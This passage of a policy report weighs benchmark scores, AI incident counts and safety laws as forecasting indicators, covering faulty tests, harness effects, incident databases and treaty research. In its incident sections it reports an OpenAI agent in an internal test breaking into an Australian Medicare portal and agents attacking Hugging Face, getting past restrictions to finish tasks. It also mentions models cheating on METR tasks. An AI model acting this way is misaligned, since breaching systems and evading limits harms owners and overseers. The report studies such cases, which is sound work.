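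Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring method predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared subject did. Their approach can still detect real differences, however. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones on tests designed to reveal this pattern.

### Passing tests and writing usable code

SWE-bench Verified has been one of the most widely used measures of AI programming ability. It consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An AI system receives a description of a fault and the project's code, then proposes a change, and automated tests check whether the change works.

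OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the full set of 500. OpenAI did not estimate how common such faults are among the other 362 problems. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description didn't give, so they rejected correct solutions that used any other name.

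Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so the final figure does not show which effect is larger. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later reported similar faults in it. The tests in both benchmarks came from open-source projects, whose programmers had written them to check one particular change, not every correct solution.

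Even code that passes a fair automated test may not be usable. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of these changes were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the original fault.

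METR made that allowance because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The AI systems' average score was 35 percentage points higher under the automated tests than under the maintainers' decisions without the allowance, and 24 points higher with it. The AI systems had only one attempt and, unlike human programmers, no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what they can do.

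If the gap were constant, officials could subtract 24 points from the test score and still use it to follow progress. METR estimated that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Among models that were the best available at release, the estimated difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the study cannot show whether the gap is growing.

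The two investigations are also in some tension. METR assumed that the automated tests never reject a change a maintainer would accept, and a small check found such a rejection on only one of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit suggests that these rejections are more common, at least on difficult problems. Both findings fit the conclusion of *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) that a score of 82% does not by itself show that an agent has 82% of the ability its testers had in mind. Someone must first establish how well the grading rule matches that ability.

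### One model with two scores

A benchmark score also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published results from two harnesses on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

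| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

*GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize.*

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) shows that turning on these features raised an earlier model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. That model was GPT-5.6 Sol.

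ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with features designed for it. The adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use its models, so it is the better guide to real work. But comparing scores from different harnesses gives a false picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

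A forecasting question that asked only whether an AI system would score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 could defensibly have been answered yes or no. Officials who choose a benchmark should therefore specify the harness and a spending limit along with the score. Even then, ARC Prize says a perfect score would not prove that a system has general intelligence, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much real work lacks.

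### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined what happens when AI tools enter ordinary work. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and compared those who started using AI tools with developers who had been similarly active at the same time a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

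| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 |

*Estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool, from Demirer and colleagues.*

An official would report a 180% increase in productivity by counting commits, but a 30% increase by counting releases. The number of new apps rose on four large app marketplaces, but total use of those apps in the first three months did not.

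Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate that extra AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with one stage shows what that means. If A is the work that AI speeds up, H is the human work that follows and both count equally, output Y is:

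Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Output is 1 when A and H are both 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises only to 1.24. However much A rises, output would not exceed 1.26.

The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, and it cannot measure quality directly. Its comparison is also weaker than a randomised trial because developers chose when to adopt the tools. But another study, using a different method, also found a modest effect for an earlier period. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI writes 29% of new functions in the Python programming language in the United States. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, this second study estimated a productivity gain of only 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it from experienced users.

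Despite these results, capability scores could come to understate economic effects. If AI systems learned to review and release software reliably, the human bottleneck could disappear quickly, and a modest rise in a benchmark might then accompany a large rise in output. A formula fitted to data from 2022–26 would not predict this change. The bottleneck may also limit harm less than it limits productivity, since a criminal who uses AI to write malicious software can skip the reviews that slow a careful company.

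### When a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to one another, near the top of the range reached so far, that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

Saturation = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²)

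Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on a test with 400 questions. The researchers calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, here 20, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. The standard error is about 9.5 points, so saturation is exp(−(4 ÷ 9.5)²), or about 0.84, which they class as high.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation, and older ones tended to be more saturated. However, the exact count depends on how many questions the calculation uses. Using all 400 questions in the example would cut the standard error to 2.1 points and the result to about 0.03, which counts as low. When the study made the same change for every benchmark, only 18% stayed in the same category, although their order barely changed. Benchmarks compiled by experts took longer to saturate. Keeping the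 answers private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be conclusive.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. The research organisation Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, some of which could take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best AI system at launch scored about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, about 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

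The figures are not perfectly comparable over time because Epoch AI replaced the original problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems that Epoch AI used for testing. There is little sign that this access explains GPT-5.4 Pro's results, since the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others.

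Even people who followed the benchmark closely did not expect such a rise. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year. The market's rules allowed for a revised set of problems of similar difficulty, which prevented an argument over which version counted.

If the officials had chosen this benchmark for their 2030 review, they would already know the result. The score would be near 100% whether progress after 2026 was slow or rapid, so they would learn almost nothing more from it. Asking when AI would first reach 50% or 90% would have kept some of the information, because an early date distinguishes fast progress from slow even after scores have reached their limit.

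A harder test can replace one that models have nearly mastered, but scores on the two are not directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra, which is near the top of another mathematics benchmark, scored 3% on Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 conjectures that were still unresolved in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Counting how often AI is used in real work gives an indicator with no fixed ceiling of difficulty. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that a quarter of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged help from AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of that rise could be due to researchers becoming more likely to disclose their use of AI.

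### Measures that combine many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tries to outlast individual benchmarks by placing many of them on one scale. It assumes that a model's expected score depends on how far its ability C exceeds the benchmark's difficulty D:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* determines how sharply scores rise with ability. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability matches the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model five steps above that scores 99.3%, and one six steps above scores 99.8%, so the benchmark barely distinguishes those two. A harder benchmark would separate them more clearly. As long as some models have taken both tests, statisticians can estimate the difficulty of each and continue the same scale.

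In Epoch AI's figures, the best model's index score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index kept rising while individual tests reached their limits. But its points have no meaning outside the index, so the officials cannot infer from a 17-point rise which jobs or attacks have become possible.

A single number may also mostly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found this problem in common statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark results, and reduced it by modelling size separately. If the Capabilities Index has the same weakness, it would be an especially poor way to judge a licensing scheme for large training runs, because a scheme that kept models smaller would lower the index almost by definition, even if it did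 not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

METR's *time horizon* measures AI capability as a length of time, which is a more natural unit than a percentage and has no upper limit. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds in half its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, although a correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

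METR's set of tasks limits how long a time horizon it can measure. In 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring longer horizons would require longer tasks, which are expensive because people have to complete them first. If the horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach about 150 working years for one person by the end of 2030. Even if it doubled only once a year, it would reach about 11 working weeks. A model's time horizon in 2030 might therefore be a useful indicator if progress slows sharply, but METR could not measure it in the same way if the recent pace continues.

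A longer horizon on METR's tasks does not prove that a model will do better at real work. The tasks have clearer goals than most jobs, and the measured horizon can depend heavily on how METR counts runs in which a model cheats. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a useful test for any new measure, which is whether it predicts performance outside the benchmark better than an existing general measure of capability does.

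### Whether a higher score is good news

If the officials learn in 2030 that AI has become much more capable, they will still have to decide whether the adviser deserves credit or blame. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected rapid progress to be more dangerous than slow progress, which suggests that a higher score indicates greater risk. But more capable systems could cure diseases, find weaknesses in computer networks before attackers do, and help researchers make later systems safer.

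Suppose AI makes ten attempts at a catastrophic attack possible over some period, and defenders, who also use AI, stop 90% of them, so one succeeds on average. Better AI then doubles the number of attempts to twenty. If it also helps defenders stop 96% of them, the average number of successful attacks falls to 0.8, but if they stop only 94%, it rises to 1.2. The benchmark score could be the same in both cases, which may be one reason forecasters rated most capability questions as weak indicators of catastrophe.

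A benchmark with "safety" in its name may still measure capability. Desai and colleagues found that several groups of safety tests, including those for ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour, agreed more closely with capability tests than with one another. A change in such a score might therefore reflect greater capability, with no separate improvement in safety.

Licensing makes it even harder to agree on whether a higher or lower score counts as success. If the scheme slows progress, an official worried about catastrophe may see a lower score as a success, while a colleague worried about lost medical research sees it as a failure. They should settle this before 2030, or the adviser could earn praise or blame for the same result depending on who conducts the review. If they can't agree, they have no basis for grading the advice by the score.

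A capability benchmark can still help officials decide when to prepare. Some harms require abilities that AI systems do not yet have, and a well-designed test could show when those abilities are close. For this purpose, officials should use the highest score that any realistic harness produces, because attackers will not limit themselves to the standard one. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings, so a 30% warning threshold applied to the official score would have missed it.

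## Incident counts and policy milestones as indicators

The officials' other two candidate indicators are the number of serious AI incidents since 2026 and the passage of a binding AI safety law. Unlike benchmark scores, which describe how AI systems perform in tests, these concern events outside the laboratory, so they seem more relevant to the question of catastrophe. But both are easy to misread. The incident count can rise because people have started looking harder for incidents, and a law can pass without changing anyone's behaviour.

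### What makes an incident count rise

An incident reaches a public count only if somebody notices it and somebody then makes it known. The count is therefore the product of four quantities:

Reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share detected × share of detected incidents disclosed

Suppose these figures describe one country in two different years:

| | 2026 | 2030 | Change |
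|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to AI systems | 1 billion | 2 billion | × 2 |
| Serious incidents per billion tasks | 100 | 75 | × 0.75 |
| Share detected | 40% | 50% | × 1.25 |
| Share of detected incidents disclosed | 50% | 80% | × 1.6 |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

True incidents rose from 100 to 150, while the share that became public doubled from 20% to 40%, so the public count tripled from 20 to 60. Use also doubled, so true incidents per task fell by a quarter. An official who saw only the public count might conclude that harm had tripled and blame the adviser.

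The incident rate per task is a better guide than the total number of incidents to how careful developers have become. The total matters more for the risk of catastrophe, because if the rate stays the same, doubling the number of tasks gives AI systems twice as many chances to go badly wrong.

Licensing could also change how much people report. Suppose that without licences the country would have 150 incidents in 2030 and learn of 30 (20%). With licences, a third of the incidents would be prevented, but developers would have to report incidents, so the country would learn of 60 out of 100. The count would double under the safer policy. Developers who feared losing their licences might instead hide incidents, which would make a harmful scheme look successful.

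### How two databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of what its maintainers call "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors also search for cases. They added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026) and 148 between May and July (Atherton, the next *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). That looks like a rise of 36% in three months.

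At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton, one of the editors, noticed manipulated videos around an election there, looked more closely at the local press, and worked backwards to find older cases that foreign media had missed. Other entries describe events from years before, including earthquake alerts that failed in Turkey in 2023. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, since they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. He says the whole record covers a fraction of what happens.

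Comparing counts by category is no more reliable. Atherton filed 12 incidents from the earlier period under two headings covering AI agents and cybersecurity, and 11 from the later period under a single combined heading. The similar counts don't establish that such incidents levelled off, because several notable cases involving agents came to light near the end of July and the editors processed them after the cutoff for that batch.

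Each incident also adds one to the total, whatever its severity. The May–July batch includes a college graduation at which a name-reading system reportedly skipped some students, and a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system. Severity labels would help, but someone has to assign them to each incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a scheme that separates tangible from intangible harms, and harms that have occurred from those that might. At the time, the scheme had been applied to 214 of the database's incidents.

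The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, automates the search for AI incidents. Its monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause harm. The models then classify each article, and the monitor gives the event the most common label among its articles.

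This is more consistent than relying on one editor's interests, but it creates other problems. The OECD adopted the method in November 2024 and began relabelling older cases to match. Until that work is complete, a jump in the count around that date could come from the software. The monitor is also likely to count articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event. The OECD's description gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

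By November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Its entries for two days that month included 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas, a forecast of job losses in Germany, Microsoft's lobbying over Chinese data-centre parts, and the deletion by Anthropic's Claude of a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. Officials worried about catastrophe would probably exclude all four. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so two careful teams could disagree about which events to count.

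The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more media attention. Measuring incidents this way adjusts for the growth of AI coverage but not for the growth of AI use. A surge of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if there were no less harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly tracks which themes gain or lose coverage relative to others. That is useful for studying public attention, but a theme can lose coverage because journalists have lost interest in it.

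Both databases depend heavily on news coverage, and the OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public. Companies know the most about their own failures but have a strong reason not to write them down, because a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but after eight years this has largely not happened. He notes that the EU and California require companies to report only the most serious cases to the authorities.

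### A breach in June, an announcement in September

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia during an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that the government later released.

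| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
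| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |

*Australian dates, from Information Age and Cyprus Mail.*

Any count of incidents for the first half of 2026 made before late September would have missed the intrusion into the Australian government health portal. The largest delay was in detection. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese promised to investigate why government systems had not noticed the intrusion. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found it only through a review of billions of agent runs, which began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A burst of reports in September therefore partly reflects how hard the company was looking in August.

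Disclosure took another six weeks. OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that the law left such notifications to their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

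The databases give different dates for the case. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists it as Incident 1707 and dates it 18 June, one day before the Australian date, probably because of the time difference. The OECD's monitor has an entry dated 10 November, the day Albanese announced his government's response. If the monitor had already recorded the breach in September, it has counted the same case twice, the second time because of the government's response.

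It is unclear whether the breach belongs in a count of serious incidents. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records, and a minister called the impact "relatively minor". Albanese agreed that the direct effects were small but called the breach a serious issue, because an agent might do the same thing somewhere more important. Judges in 2030 would probably leave the case out if they looked only at harm, but would include it if they were interested in how AI agents behave.

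### Whether small incidents warn of disasters

Even a perfect count of incidents would help predict catastrophes only if small and large incidents share causes. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurer, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones proportionally.

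Managers at BP's Texas City oil refinery treated its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was under control. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

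Injury rates mostly record falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. A company can reduce these with handrails and protective gloves while its alarms and pressure vessels deteriorate. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (US Chemical Safety Board, 2007) found that the vent stack involved in the Texas City disaster had released dangerous amounts of flammable material eight times in earlier years, and that operators had often let the liquid in the tower rise too high during start-ups. Those events had the same cause as the disaster, and a count of them would have been a far more useful warning than the injury rate.

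Broader studies disagree about how well small accidents predict fatal ones. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) found that large US airlines with more non-fatal incidents did not have higher passenger death rates and, if anything, had lower ones. Fatal crashes were so rare that luck could account for much of this, and airlines with good safety practices may also report more incidents. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used much more data, from over 25,000 US mining sites across 13 years, and found that sites with more of the less severe injuries were more likely to have a death later. This pattern may have held because miners' minor and fatal injuries often involve the same machinery and working conditions.

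This is a reason to count AI incidents by cause. Scams and impersonation made up 27 of the 148 cases in the May–July batch, while agents and cybersecurity made up 11. If scams and impersonation fell by half and the agent and cybersecurity cases, which most resemble a loss of control, doubled, the total would drop slightly, to about 146. In the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, agents got past restrictions to complete a task, so a rise in breaches of this kind would be more worrying than a rise in fake celebrity advertisements. Nobody knows yet whether even these breaches are precursors to an AI catastrophe, as the tower's earlier overflows were to the explosion.

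### Data that would improve an incident count

Usage data is the simplest addition to incident counts. If developers reported how many tasks their systems carried out, officials could calculate the number of incidents per task. Ideally they would do this for each kind of system, since a billion chatbot replies carry different risks from a billion actions by agents with access to computer networks.

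Officials also need to estimate how many incidents go unreported. Random audits of AI systems' logs would help, but they would rarely catch serious incidents. If these occurred 75 times per billion tasks, an auditor who examined a million tasks would probably find none. The auditor could look for a more common warning sign, such as an agent working around a block. If that happened once in 10,000 tasks, the same million tasks would include about 100 examples, enough to reveal a large change from one year to the next without relying on incident reports.

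Ecologists have a different method for estimating the size of an animal population they can't fully count, and it works for incidents too. Suppose journalists find 60 incidents and insurers' claims reveal 50, with 20 on both lists. Insurers found a third of the journalists' cases, so perhaps they found a third of all cases:

Estimated true total = (60 × 50) ÷ 20 = 150

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers would badly violate this assumption. If shared sources raised the overlap to 30, the estimate would drop to 100, and officials would greatly underestimate how many incidents they had missed.

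Incident counts also need to be corrected for reporting delays. If past records show that only a quarter of the incidents from the three months before a review are public by the time of the review, five reports from that period suggest an eventual total of about 20. This correction works only if databases store the date of the event separately from the date of the report and the delays stay fairly stable.

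A new reporting law would make later incident counts hard to compare with earlier ones, because they would include incidents that nobody had to disclose before. Officials could run the old and new methods side by side for a year. If the old method found 60 cases and the new one 120, they could halve later figures when comparing them with earlier years. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because companies are already used to sharing information about weaknesses. A count of security incidents would be narrower than the officials want but probably more complete.

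### From an announcement to an outcome

A law seems easier to judge than an incident count, because the legislature either passes it or does not. But the law affects the risk of catastrophe only through a series of later events. In the licensing case, these would be:

1. Announcement: the government promises to license large training runs.
2. Enactment: the legislature passes the law.
3. Force: the date arrives from which developers must have a licence.
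4. Enforcement: a regulator inspects developers and penalises those who break the rules.
5. Changed conduct: developers take precautions they would otherwise have skipped, or abandon dangerous runs.
6. Outcome: the risk of catastrophe falls.

Most policy questions on forecasting platforms concern the first two steps, since these have clear dates and official documents. Suppose an enacted law has an 80% chance of taking effect on schedule, a 60% chance of serious enforcement if it does, and a 50% chance of changing what developers do if it is enforced. Even if an adviser correctly predicts that the law will pass, the government then has only a 24% chance (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5) of getting the change in conduct it wanted.

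Australia's response to the Medicare breach shows how an announcement can be mistaken for a completed policy. On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and misbehaving systems, and that a new regulator would be able to impose large penalties. The OECD's monitor summarised this as "Australia Establishes AI Regulator", but the government had accepted 18 recommendations and planned to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. An automated resolver that relied on the headline could have recorded a regulator that did not yet exist. The quality of enforcement will also depend less on the date of the vote than on where the government finds people qualified to test the models, a question raised by the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents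 technology workers.

### Europe, Anthropic and the White House

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, so a forecaster who expected Europe to enact binding rules by 2025 was correct. The Act's central duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were mostly due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, starting in December 2026.

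Enforcement has followed a separate schedule. Under the EU AI Act as originally adopted, bans on a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, applied from February 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. If officials found few fines by the end of 2026, they would not know whether companies had complied, regulators had not yet looked, or investigations were still under way.

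A company's pledge has fewer steps, and the company can also take it back. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An official who had counted the original pledge as progress would have had to undo that count.

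Anthropic's conduct then moved in the opposite direction from its policy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These measures were much narrower than a pause in development, and recent security failures, rather than any lasting commitment, may have prompted them. Still, officials who tracked only written promises would have recorded a retreat without seeing that the company had taken these precautions.

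On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump had said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The signing would meet a milestone that requires the leading companies to agree to safety measures, but not one that requires binding law. The accord's effect on conduct will depend on whether auditors get access to unreleased models and whether anyone acts on their findings.

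These cases also show that the steps can be skipped or happen out of order. Companies sometimes change their behaviour before a law takes effect, or without one, and the US directive of June 2026 restricted access to two models without a new AI safety statute.

### What human rights treaties changed

Researchers have studied a similar problem with human rights treaties for more than two decades. Ratification, by which a country formally binds itself to a treaty, is easy to date, but torture and unfair trials are much harder to observe. Oona Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared ratification with records of genocide, torture, unfair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly 40 years. Ratifying countries often behaved no better than she would otherwise have expected, and in some comparisons worse.

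Hathaway's explanation was that countries can win approval by ratifying treaties while facing little pressure to comply, since few treaties are strongly enforced. Ratification may even relieve pressure for real reform. If the same holds for AI, a government criticized after a serious incident might pass a weak law to stop the criticism.

Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks (2003), in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties*, replied that her data could not support such a pessimistic reading. A country that joins a treaty may become more open to investigators, who then document more of the abuse that was already happening. Goodman and Jinks also saw ratification as one moment in a longer process through which countries absorb a norm, so comparing conditions before and after ratification could miss much of the effect.

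Most scores of government abuse come from annual reports by bodies such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss argued that the people who write these reports have become stricter and better informed, so the same conduct earns a worse score than it once did. After adjusting for this with a statistical model, he found that human rights had improved. In later work, he found that countries that ratified treaties tended to have better records. Human rights scores, which cover decades, have the same problem as incident counts when a growing share of incidents is detected.

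The correction is disputed too. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced Fariss's data on torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers and got the same improving trend. They concluded that his model relied almost entirely on records of mass killing. When they changed the model so that other abuses could count equally, the improvement disappeared. Ratification may therefore look harmful, useless or helpful depending on how researchers adjust for changes in reporting.

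In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties had the clearest benefits in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People there had both a reason to demand their rights and some ability to use the treaty in courts and politics. Stable democracies had less to change, and in harsh dictatorships few people could use a treaty. For AI laws, the equivalent question would be who can act when a developer breaks the rules, for example a regulator with its own engineers, a court that will hear a complaint, or employees with legal protection for speaking out.

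### Evidence that a law is working

Officials in the licensing case could therefore ask several questions about later steps instead of one about enactment. They could ask whether developers need a licence by a stated date, whether the regulator has enough qualified staff to inspect every licensed run, and whether it has ever refused a licence or stopped a run. No single answer would be enough. If the regulator has never refused a licence, it may be weak, or developers may have stopped submitting dangerous proposals because they expect a refusal.

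Random inspections would say more about conduct than the number of penalties, which rises with both wrongdoing and effort by the regulator. Suppose inspectors check randomly chosen projects before and after the law takes effect, and record how many lack basic security. Among developers that need licences, the share falls from 20% to 10%. Among similar developers just below the size limit, it falls from 20% to 15%. Much of the improvement might have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of licensing is:

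(20 − 10) − (20 − 15) = 5 percentage points

The estimate assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without the law, and it will be too low if smaller developers copy the precautions that the law requires of larger ones. It also requires inspections before the law takes effect, because a government that waits until 2030 to decide how to judge the scheme will have no earlier figures to compare with.

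## How indicators lose validity when they become targets

Officials can learn from an incident count or a benchmark score as long as nobody has much reason to change it. Once it becomes a target, it comes under *Goodhart pressure*, which is selection, training or reward that shifts an indicator's value and so can stop it from tracking the outcome.

### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money measures and national income had broken down, often most severely for the measure a bank had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once policymakers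 try to use it for control. In his own account, reproduced in the blog entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls this remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. He also accepts that the oil shock and high inflation of those years would have weakened the relationships anyway.

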